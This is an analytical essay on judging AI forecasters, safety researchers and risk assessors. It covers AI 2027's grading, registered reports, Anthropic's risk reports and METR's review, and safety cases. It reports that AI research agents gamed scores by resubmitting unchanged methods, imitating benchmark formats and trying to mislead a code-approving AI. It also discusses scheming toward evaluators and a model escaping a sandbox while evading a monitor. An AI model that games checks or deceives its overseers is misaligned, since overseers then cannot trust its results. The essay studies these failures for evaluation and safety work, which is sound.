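- **How to average.** The mean pace over the 15 separate predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66%.
- **Which prediction to grade.** METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task (in human working time) that AI can complete with 80% reliability. This "time horizon" had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph they had publicized.
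- **What had happened.** Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up AI research, so the authors compared their prediction with their own later estimate. They had also lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. They told Second Thoughts that this accounted for most of their low grade on the question, rather than slower growth since then.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave most prominence to the lower average, so they don't seem to have flattered themselves. But a forecaster with more to lose could have reported 84% and defended it just as easily.

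*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the story again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70 to 90%. The authors had removed some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from the change in questions. One of the removed predictions was badly wrong. The story had SWE-Bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85%, but the best real score was 74.5%. The authors also wondered whether they should have measured public concern differently, after it turned out to be their largest error. They may be right, but people are more likely to notice that a question is badly worded when they have got it wrong.

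These grades also differ from a Brier score in what they measure. A story follows one path and gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether events its authors considered 70% likely happened 70% of the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team accepted less plausibility in exchange for detail. A detailed story can be useful even if its author thinks any particular version is unlikely.

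An outsider's grading avoids some of these problems. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) assessed predictions that Kokotajlo published in 2021 and judged 7 of 9 completely right for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* cited the same forecasts as his credentials. It said that he had got everything right, then listed exceptions. The record may well be impressive, but it is hard to say how impressive without knowing how other people would have done on the same predictions.

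Forecasters who grade themselves can at least make their verdicts easy to check. The State of AI Report (2026) publishes a reason for each verdict, never rewords a prediction afterwards and warns readers to be suspicious of its "partials". Of its ten forecasts from 2025, it counted two hits, five partials and three misses. Its success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how a reader treats the partials. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outsider's scorecard for an essay of the same name, lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

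### Why a good year proves less than it seems

Many AI forecasts depend on the same few causes. Suppose a new training method is equally likely to work or fail, and scores on ten tests will all rise quickly if it works and slowly if it fails. A forecaster who knows nothing and guesses "quickly" for all ten has a 50% chance of a perfect record. If the ten results were independent, her chance would be about one in a thousand.

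Real AI measures are related, though not that closely. According to Epoch's article, scores on different tests tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If the luck in any two of the 15 graded predictions from *AI 2027* had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), then by the formula for shared luck given earlier, all 15 together would provide less evidence than two independent predictions.

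A forecast of general AI can depend just as heavily on one or two numbers. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on the work of Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built earlier models of when very powerful AI would arrive. They were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while the retrospective puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient, and 200% a year about 240 times. This error, together with a few smaller ones in the same direction, was enough to make the forecast wrong. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the number she was least sure of. She later came third among the 421 people in the survey for 2025. Judging her only by the model would give a very different view of her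 skill from judging her only by the survey.

Forecasters can also mistake agreement that comes from shared assumptions for independent confirmation. In the August 2026 update, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date for AI that can replace human programmers. One extrapolated METR's time horizons, another how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third revenue. He called the results independent because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and he became somewhat more confident. But the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the level of ability needed. They share a forecast of how fast AI will approach that level, so if progress slows, all three dates will be too early.

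Comparing forecasters who answered the same questions removes only some of this luck. In a year of fast progress, those who always expect fast progress will beat those who always expect slow progress, whether or not they know more. Adding more test scores from the same year won't help much. An evaluator learns more from forecasts made over several years, and from questions whose answers depend on different causes, such as questions about revenue and public opinion.

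### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

Even a long record of accurate short-term forecasts might not show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

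That result is about people's views of long-term risk. Nobody has shown whether near-term accuracy predicts accuracy about long-term risk, because the long-term questions have no answers yet. Even if all the accurate forecasters had agreed that the risk was low, they could have shared a mistake, as most participants did about AI's progress in mathematics.

The tournament could also have missed a modest correlation between skill and views. With 169 people, a correlation usually has to be at least 0.15 to be statistically significant. Accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, which lowers the measured correlation. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the differences in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as only about 0.15.

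More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over five to eight. A strong relationship would give some reason to expect them to be accurate over longer periods too, though forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead than eight years.

### What evaluators can use instead of outcomes

An evaluator who can't wait for a question to resolve can have other forecasters rate each person's reasons. The 2022 tournament went further and rewarded participants for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If a question resolves, the organizers can check whether a reader's forecast was more accurate after reading the explanation than before. For questions about extinction, they can tell only whether the reader's forecast changed, not whether it improved.

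In the 2017 experiment, ratings of forecasters' reasons had a correlation of about 0.27 with accuracy on short-term questions, accounting for about 7% of the differences between forecasters. No comparable figure exists for long-term questions. Ratings may also favor conventional opinions, because people tend to find an argument more convincing if they already agree with its conclusion. For example, someone who gave AI an even chance in 2022 of winning a mathematics gold medal by mid-2025 would have needed to persuade superforecasters who put the chance near 2% to get a good rating from them.

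A second option is to analyze the text of forecasters' explanations. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) looked for features of written explanations that track accuracy. An evaluator can identify such features in explanations of resolved forecasts, then look for them in explanations of unresolved ones. For example, a program might count how often a forecaster compares an event with similar past events.

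This assumes that whatever helps people predict next year's elections also helps them predict the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the technology is unlike anything before it, comparisons with past events could even mislead people, and a score that rewards such comparisons would favor those who expect the future to resemble the past. Like a count of revisions, such a score is also easy to game, because a forecaster can choose her number first and then have a language model add three historical comparisons.

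Reading forecasters' reasons can reveal definite errors, however. Some people in the survey for 2025 predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible average according to an estimate in Epoch's article. Others seem to have started from a best score of 55% on SWE-Bench Verified when a newer model had already reached 72%. Anyone who checked their reasoning could have found these mistakes in January, without waiting for the results in December.

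The third option is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues developed for questions that may never have an answer. It works like this:

1. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Members of each group predict the other group's median forecast.
3. The organizer pays people according to how close they come.

If a forecaster doesn't know what the others think but believes they are capable and well informed, her best guess is that they will reach the same conclusion she does after thinking hard. This gives her a reason to work out the true probability, and the organizer can pay her immediately.

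The method works only if the median forecast is a good approximation of the truth. The 2022 tournament generally supports using the median, since median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. But the medians were not clearly more accurate than extending current trends, and the superforecasters as a group were badly wrong about AI. The method would have given a perfect score to anyone who exactly predicted that group's mistaken forecasts.

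Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward conformity more directly than the other two methods. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to think that an event has a 20% chance, but knows that the other group will say 3%. Under reciprocal scoring, she would score best by saying 3%, and the organizer would lose the private information that made her worth asking. Under the Brier score, if she is right about the 20%, she would average 0.32 by being honest and a worse 0.38 by saying 3%. Asking her separately for her own view and her reasons could partly remedy this, though she would have no financial incentive to take those questions seriously.

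### Reviewing the *AI 2027* model before 2027

An evaluator can also check whether a forecast follows from its stated assumptions. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) did this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, reading the code of the model behind *AI 2027* and rebuilding parts of it. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding work of its best engineers much faster and more cheaply.

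The simpler version of the model started with METR's time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and assumed that the next doubling would take 4.5 months. It then calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required length at ten years, and another forecaster put it at six weeks. Finally, the model moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

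In one variant, which received 40 to 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for endless doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. titotal pointed out that this is true even if AI can at first do only tasks that take a human a billionth of a second.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily AI improves depends on how capable it already is. It also defends the model's infinite time horizon on the grounds that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, by the project's definition, no limit to its horizon. titotal had shown how much the forecast depended on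 this assumption, but nobody could tell from the code whether it was true.

The code did contain a plain error in how it calculated the speedup from AI's help. The authors thought that AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The program filled in the values between these in the wrong way. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two methods give:

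What the program did: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

What the authors intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

titotal found the symptom by running the model backwards. It implied a speedup of about 0.6 in 2022, as if researchers had worked more slowly with AI than they would have without it. The authors accepted that this was a bug. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, correcting it moved the median date about nine months later. With further corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 from a fund they had advertised for this purpose.

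titotal also discovered that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model at all. The authors agreed and apologized. This was the graph against which progress later scored 0.66, while it scored 1.04 against the model itself. Without the review, anyone grading the forecast by its outcome might have graded the wrong curve.

The authors still considered their model one of the best available, and decided that they should have given the variant with ever-faster doublings more weight, not less. Tetlock's social contingency model predicts that people will harden a position they have already taken in public, and this could be an example. But the authors also gave new arguments for the change, and they moved their main result by more than two years, which someone hardening a position probably would not have done. The critic also withdrew a charge of falsehood after finding the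 supposedly missing number in a table.

The review could not show when superhuman coders will arrive. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* includes six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some points. They put the date anywhere from 2026 to never. Correcting a mistake can make a forecast less accurate if the mistake was cancelling out another one. If a superhuman coder arrives in August 2027, the original forecast will look excellent, and an evaluator who knows only the outcome will probably overrate the method behind it.

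Reviews like this are also easy to do badly. Hundreds of people commented on *AI 2027* before publication, according to its authors, though some saw only parts of it. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had already looked through the code and rejected the ever-faster doublings, but had missed several of the problems that titotal found. A forecaster should therefore expect some errors to survive any review. Lifland had allowed for this by setting his own median at 2030 when the model's was December 2028.

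## Judging AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems, so the outcome that matters most is harm that doesn't happen. Suppose a company uses a researcher's method to make its next model less deceptive, and the model causes no disaster. The method may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous. To tell which, an evaluator would have to know what the model would have done without the method.

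Evaluators therefore fall back on proxies such as publications, reputation and higher scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). Publications are a noisy measure. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second figure follows roughly from the first. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 24, each rejects 12 of the 25 that the other accepts.

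Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research, which aims to make AI act as its developers intend, has no clear criteria for success, and that human judgment of it is systematically flawed. If AI systems did this research, they could therefore produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers' work presumably carries some of the same risk, because reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will approve work that depends on it.

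Ouchi thought that organizations could not judge research laboratories by either their methods or their results. Researchers in other sciences have since found a practical way to judge at least some research by its method.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

Sluga recommended registered reports for research on accountability. Journals accept these papers before anyone collects the data. Reviewers judge the question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, and can ask for changes. After the study, they check only whether the researchers followed the plan and drew justified conclusions. Registered reports thus apply the remedy for outcome bias described earlier, which is to rate a decision before its result is known. Chambers, who helped create the format, and Tzavella say in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (2022) that its purpose is to counter this bias.

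*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only 90% of honest reports would be positive.

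But the gap doesn't measure how much bias the format removes. Chambers and Tzavella note that researchers who know a journal will publish their study anyway may test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract people who were already careful. About half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications, which may fail more often than original studies. The comparison papers also came from different journals and covered different topics. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) addressed this by matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible. The registered reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses.

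*Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons with smaller gaps, which also included studies whose authors had recorded a plan without any promise of publication. In one, 64% of the studies with recorded plans had positive results, against 79% of ordinary papers. In the other, the shares were 48% and 66%. A journal's promise to publish may matter more than a recorded plan, but the ordinary papers also differed a great deal between comparisons.

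The format also has an older precedent in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published registered reports alongside ordinary papers for 17 years from the mid-1970s. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the two kinds of paper and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the format had helped reduce questionable research practices. Their comparison was observational, so other differences between the papers could explain the result.

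Fewer positive results could also mean duller or weaker studies. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), each reviewer rated a paper's question and methods before reading its results. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics in the same journals. Registered reports had higher average ratings on every criterion. The differences were large for rigor and overall quality but slight for novelty.

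Reviewers were only partly blind to which papers were registered reports, so some may have recognized the format and rated those papers generously. Chambers and Tzavella report that the results held even among reviewers who were neutral or skeptical about the format. However, the format was not assigned at random, and even a single author may save her best-planned studies for it. The sample also contained only published papers, so the ratings would not show whether journals had turned away unusual proposals at the first stage.

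AI researchers can submit registered reports to at least one prominent journal, since Nature Communications' *Expanding registered reports* (2022) opened the format to all fields. The format should suit a test of whether a certain training method makes models less deceptive. It is less suited to an open-ended search for unknown failures, since it is not designed for purely exploratory work, according to Chambers and Tzavella. Review of the plan also typically delays the start of the research by several months, during which a newer model may replace the one in the plan. Researchers could reduce that problem by registering the test and a rule for choosing the model, rather than naming the model.

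Results still have some influence even when a journal has promised to ignore them. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings received more citations in both formats. An employer who counts citations therefore rewards researchers partly for how their studies turned out.

### Judging the work or judging what produced it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) asks how people could come to trust alignment research done by AI systems. He distinguishes between output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Output-focused evaluation examines the research itself, for example by checking an argument for flaws or repeating an experiment. Process-focused evaluation examines the system that produced the research, using methods such as studying how it behaves on other tasks or looking inside it for signs of what it is trying to do.

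Carlsmith's terms don't exactly match process and outcome accountability. Someone who reads a paper's methods section is evaluating output in Carlsmith's sense, but under process accountability, researchers answer for their methods. A good paper is also only an output, while the outcome safety funders care about is whether it prevents harm.

Output-focused evaluation is easiest when research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Experiments are harder to judge because someone must decide whether they answer the question, but other researchers can repeat them. Conceptual work is the hardest to judge. If a researcher argues that a certain kind of AI would never resist being switched off, evaluators may be able to do little more than think about the argument. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* calls this a comparatively weak form of evaluation. AI assistants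 could help people check such work, but Carlsmith doubts that they would enable, for example, average online workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

Process-focused evaluation can help where the output is hard to judge, provided the evaluator can also watch the same researcher work on problems with known answers. If an AI system finds 95 of 100 errors planted in safety arguments, that is some reason to trust it on an argument nobody else can check. But the inference fails if the system behaves well only when it expects someone to check. Carlsmith therefore considers it especially important to detect scheming, in which an AI deliberately misleads the people evaluating it. If evaluators can rule out scheming, he thinks studying the AI's behavior could be extremely powerful even if they can't see much of what happens inside it.

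Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, since they expect serious errors even without scheming. They disagree with Carlsmith partly about how far good performance on checkable problems carries over to problems that people judge badly. Somebody already knew how to make each of the planted errors in the example, so an AI that finds them might still miss a mistake that its human teachers share.

Evaluators can't look inside human researchers, but they can also judge them by their record on checkable problems. A researcher whose experiments other laboratories have replicated has probably earned some trust on questions that nobody can test yet. Such a record may not carry over to those questions, though. The forecasting tournaments raised the same difficulty, because nobody knows whether accuracy about next year predicts accuracy about 2100.

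### Researchers scored on measured results

Two studies from 2026 show what these kinds of evaluation can catch. Both evaluated research by AI agents, which have no careers to protect, so the results show more about the evaluation methods than about how human researchers would respond to them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. One was sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

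The score started from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers then took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 0% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only some of the benchmarks. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

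On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also tested one leading method for each problem in longer simulated conversations, where it nearly always reduced the bad behavior. Both results are better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise, because the agents could not tailor their methods to either test.

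The comparison with human researchers is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. On all seven problems the humans addressed, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either failed the check on general abilities or scored zero. A second attempt might have fixed these faults.

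The agents also had more chances to be lucky. Their best method on each problem was the best of about 150, while the humans had about four ideas per problem. If all the methods are equally good and luck gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 will look about 5 points better than it is, and the best of four about 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Chen and Kirchner were both affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

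Scores alone would have missed some misconduct. Another AI read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, where it would have looked like a real improvement to anyone who saw only the scores. In other cases, agents made their training data imitate a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the AI that had to approve their code.

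The study also resembled a registered report in one way. Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and couldn't edit the paper after seeing the score. A monitor rejected methods whose code differed materially from the paper's description. This stopped agents from inventing a rationale afterwards, but the researchers still chose the winning methods by their scores.

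The scores could not cover dangers that had no benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures often have none, and that their methods might damage abilities they didn't measure. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Judging safety researchers only by such scores would give them little reason to look for dangers that nobody has measured yet.

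### Finished engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended task. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of computing credit and time on specialized processors to write a paper on each question. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

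The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their computers and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the research. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. In the study of tables, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

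These papers might have scored well on a checklist of good research practice. The agents reported negative results, ran many extra checks and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their findings to make a better story. But it took someone who had spent months on the same question to see that the experiments couldn't support the conclusions.

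Process accountability in research can mean checking whether a researcher shared her code and reported her failures, or judging whether she chose a test that could answer the question. Almost anyone can check whether the code was shared, but judging the test takes expertise.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents repeatedly asked for reviews of their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and both left more than half of their credit for running the model unspent. They revised a great deal without reconsidering their approach, which an evaluator who counted only reviews and revisions would have missed. The AI reviewer's skill is also uncertain, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

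The expert reviews have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some leaders of the project were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose that this could have affected their design and interpretation. Two papers are also a very small sample. Another attempt at the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems, so it is less likely that one model or piece of software caused them.

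Both studies mainly used the same model but give very different impressions of its ability as a researcher. Chen and colleagues had already decided what would count as success, and the agents only had to find a way to achieve it. In the other study, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they did this badly. An organization that hires people to choose research questions should therefore be careful about judging candidates by benchmark gains.

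### Funding rare large successes

The best argument for judging researchers by results is that a few projects may produce most of the benefit. Suppose a funder can support ordinary projects, each with a 90% chance of producing 2 units of benefit, or unusual ones, each with a 5% chance of producing 100. The unusual projects produce 5 units each on average, and the ordinary ones only 1.8. A funder who accepts many failures for a few large successes will therefore produce more benefit on average than one who picks the projects most likely to work.

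Such a funder can't learn much from one project, or even from 20. With 20 unusual projects, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail, even though funding them was the right decision. With 60, the chance falls to about 5%. Results are therefore a better test of a large portfolio than of the individual researchers in it, most of whom will fail through no fault of their own. If the funder punishes them for failing, they will propose projects that are more likely to succeed next time.

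Method reviews can also discourage unusual work. *Pre-results review* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, considers a carefully designed experiment on extrasensory perception. Reviewers who judge the plan would probably reject it because no good theory suggests that it will work, even though finding a real effect would be a great discovery. The first study of an unlikely idea may therefore never get support, while a second could cite the success of the first.

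Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by asking how much people would learn if an idea worked, as well as how likely it is to work. They can also allow methods that don't fit a checklist. But they still have to recognize an important idea before it has succeeded, and they may reject the ideas that differ most from their own beliefs.

Judging by results doesn't guarantee variety either. Chen and colleagues let their agents use almost any training method and rewarded only the score, yet 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy relied on the same basic technique. When the researchers required more novel methods on two problems, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations on one and worse on the other. A funder who wants unusual research may have to ask for it.

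Investors in new companies eventually see which one made a fortune, but funders of AI safety also have to judge researchers whose greatest success might be a disaster that never occurs. Funders can see more modest successes, such as other researchers adopting a tool, as Chen and colleagues did when they used the auditing tool Petri for their simulated conversations. Adoption is still only a proxy for success, since people may adopt a tool because it is convenient.

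Funders could combine early review with some freedom to take risks. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes trials of an arrangement in which researchers apply for a grant and journal acceptance at the same time, before they have results. A safety funder could use this arrangement for studies with a clear hypothesis and reserve a separate part of its budget for exploratory projects. It could judge the exploratory part every few years by its best results, without holding individual failures against the researchers.

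## Judging those who assess the risks of AI systems

AI companies and some outside groups assess whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe. If an assessor calls the risk low and several years pass without a catastrophe, that is weak evidence that she assessed the risk well, because several years could also pass without one if the risk were very high.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator can rule out, at the 95% level, any value of p that gives a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains is

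p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. Few people would put the yearly risk at 45%, but they need evidence beyond the clean record to rule it out. A clean record also doesn't help much in choosing between assessors, for the same reason that an evaluator would learn little about extinction forecasters from humanity's survival.

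Assuming a constant risk probably makes the record look more useful than it is, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If the risk starts at 1% and doubles every year, there is a 72% chance of five clean years, but the risk in the sixth year is 32%. Combining the records of several companies helps only if their risks are independent. Five companies with five clean years each would lower the upper limit on a single company's annual risk to 11%, but companies that use similar methods and safeguards could all have the same weakness.

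An evaluator who can't wait for a catastrophe has to judge assessors by their process, or by lesser failures that happen more often.

### Four ways of holding assessors accountable

Most of the accountability that exists is for process. These are the main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who answers to whom | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Staff to executives, who inform the board and a trust; sometimes the company to outside reviewers | Whether the evidence supports the company's view of the risk | Executives can delay a model; outside reviewers can criticize the report |
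| OpenAI's safety cases | Development teams to internal safety bodies | Whether the safeguards are good enough to continue | Training or release can stop |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies to outside researchers and the public | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Public criticism |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Large developers to an auditor and state officials | Compliance with the law and the developer's own safety framework | Fines for breaking the law |

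### Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

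Staff experts draft the report and other employees criticize it. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

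Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. About once a year, it also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass that review even if its carefully documented assessment was wrong.

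Later versions gave the trust more power. According to Anthropic's published change log, the trust has been able to request outside reviews since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request a review for the August report.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has reached twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That seems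 close to meeting the second condition, although the policy refers to capabilities in general. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met either condition, and a co-founder said it would soon publish its own analysis.

GovAI, a research organization, welcomed the added transparency but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### What one outside review found

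METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assesses Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own had become too easy to be informative, so its conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which the review examines in detail.

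The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%". An employee who thought the chance was 1% therefore gave the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, and a 49% chance would hardly support the claim that the risk was very low.

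Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up just with the people who gave worrying answers can only reduce the number of worrying answers. One of the five also never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16.

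METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could speed up progress dangerously while people still chose the direction of the work.

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The lack of such reports was useful evidence because a model that could do this work would probably have been seen doing it within months. A model with a small chance of causing a disaster could go unnoticed for much longer.

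An evaluator who looked only at whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would have missed all these faults, and the company could have used the same weak survey to assess a more dangerous model. METR recommended larger surveys, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%".

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in ways that would settle two of its objections, the more serious of which was about the employee who had not answered the question. It published a second version of its review that took the expected revisions into account. METR had also written two versions of an earlier review, one for the February version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage and one for the revised version that Anthropic sent in March (METR, 2026). Outside review can therefore lead companies to correct what they publish, but there is less evidence that it affects what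 they do. METR published its review of the research section in May, three months after the report, and the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, and it let METR mention publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

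### Safety cases at OpenAI

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

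In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results matter, rather than just list the tests a model has passed, so a reviewer can look for the weak step in the argument. Suppose a developer claims that a model can harm outside systems only if it escapes from its test environment and a monitor fails to notice. If each failure has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of all escapes, the chance is 2.5%, ten times as high. In that case, the developer's conclusion would be wrong even if its tests of each safeguard were sound.

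OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards). OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its suggestions included tamper-proof records of agents' actions and monitoring that can automatically pause a run. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines did not cover how people use a model after training.

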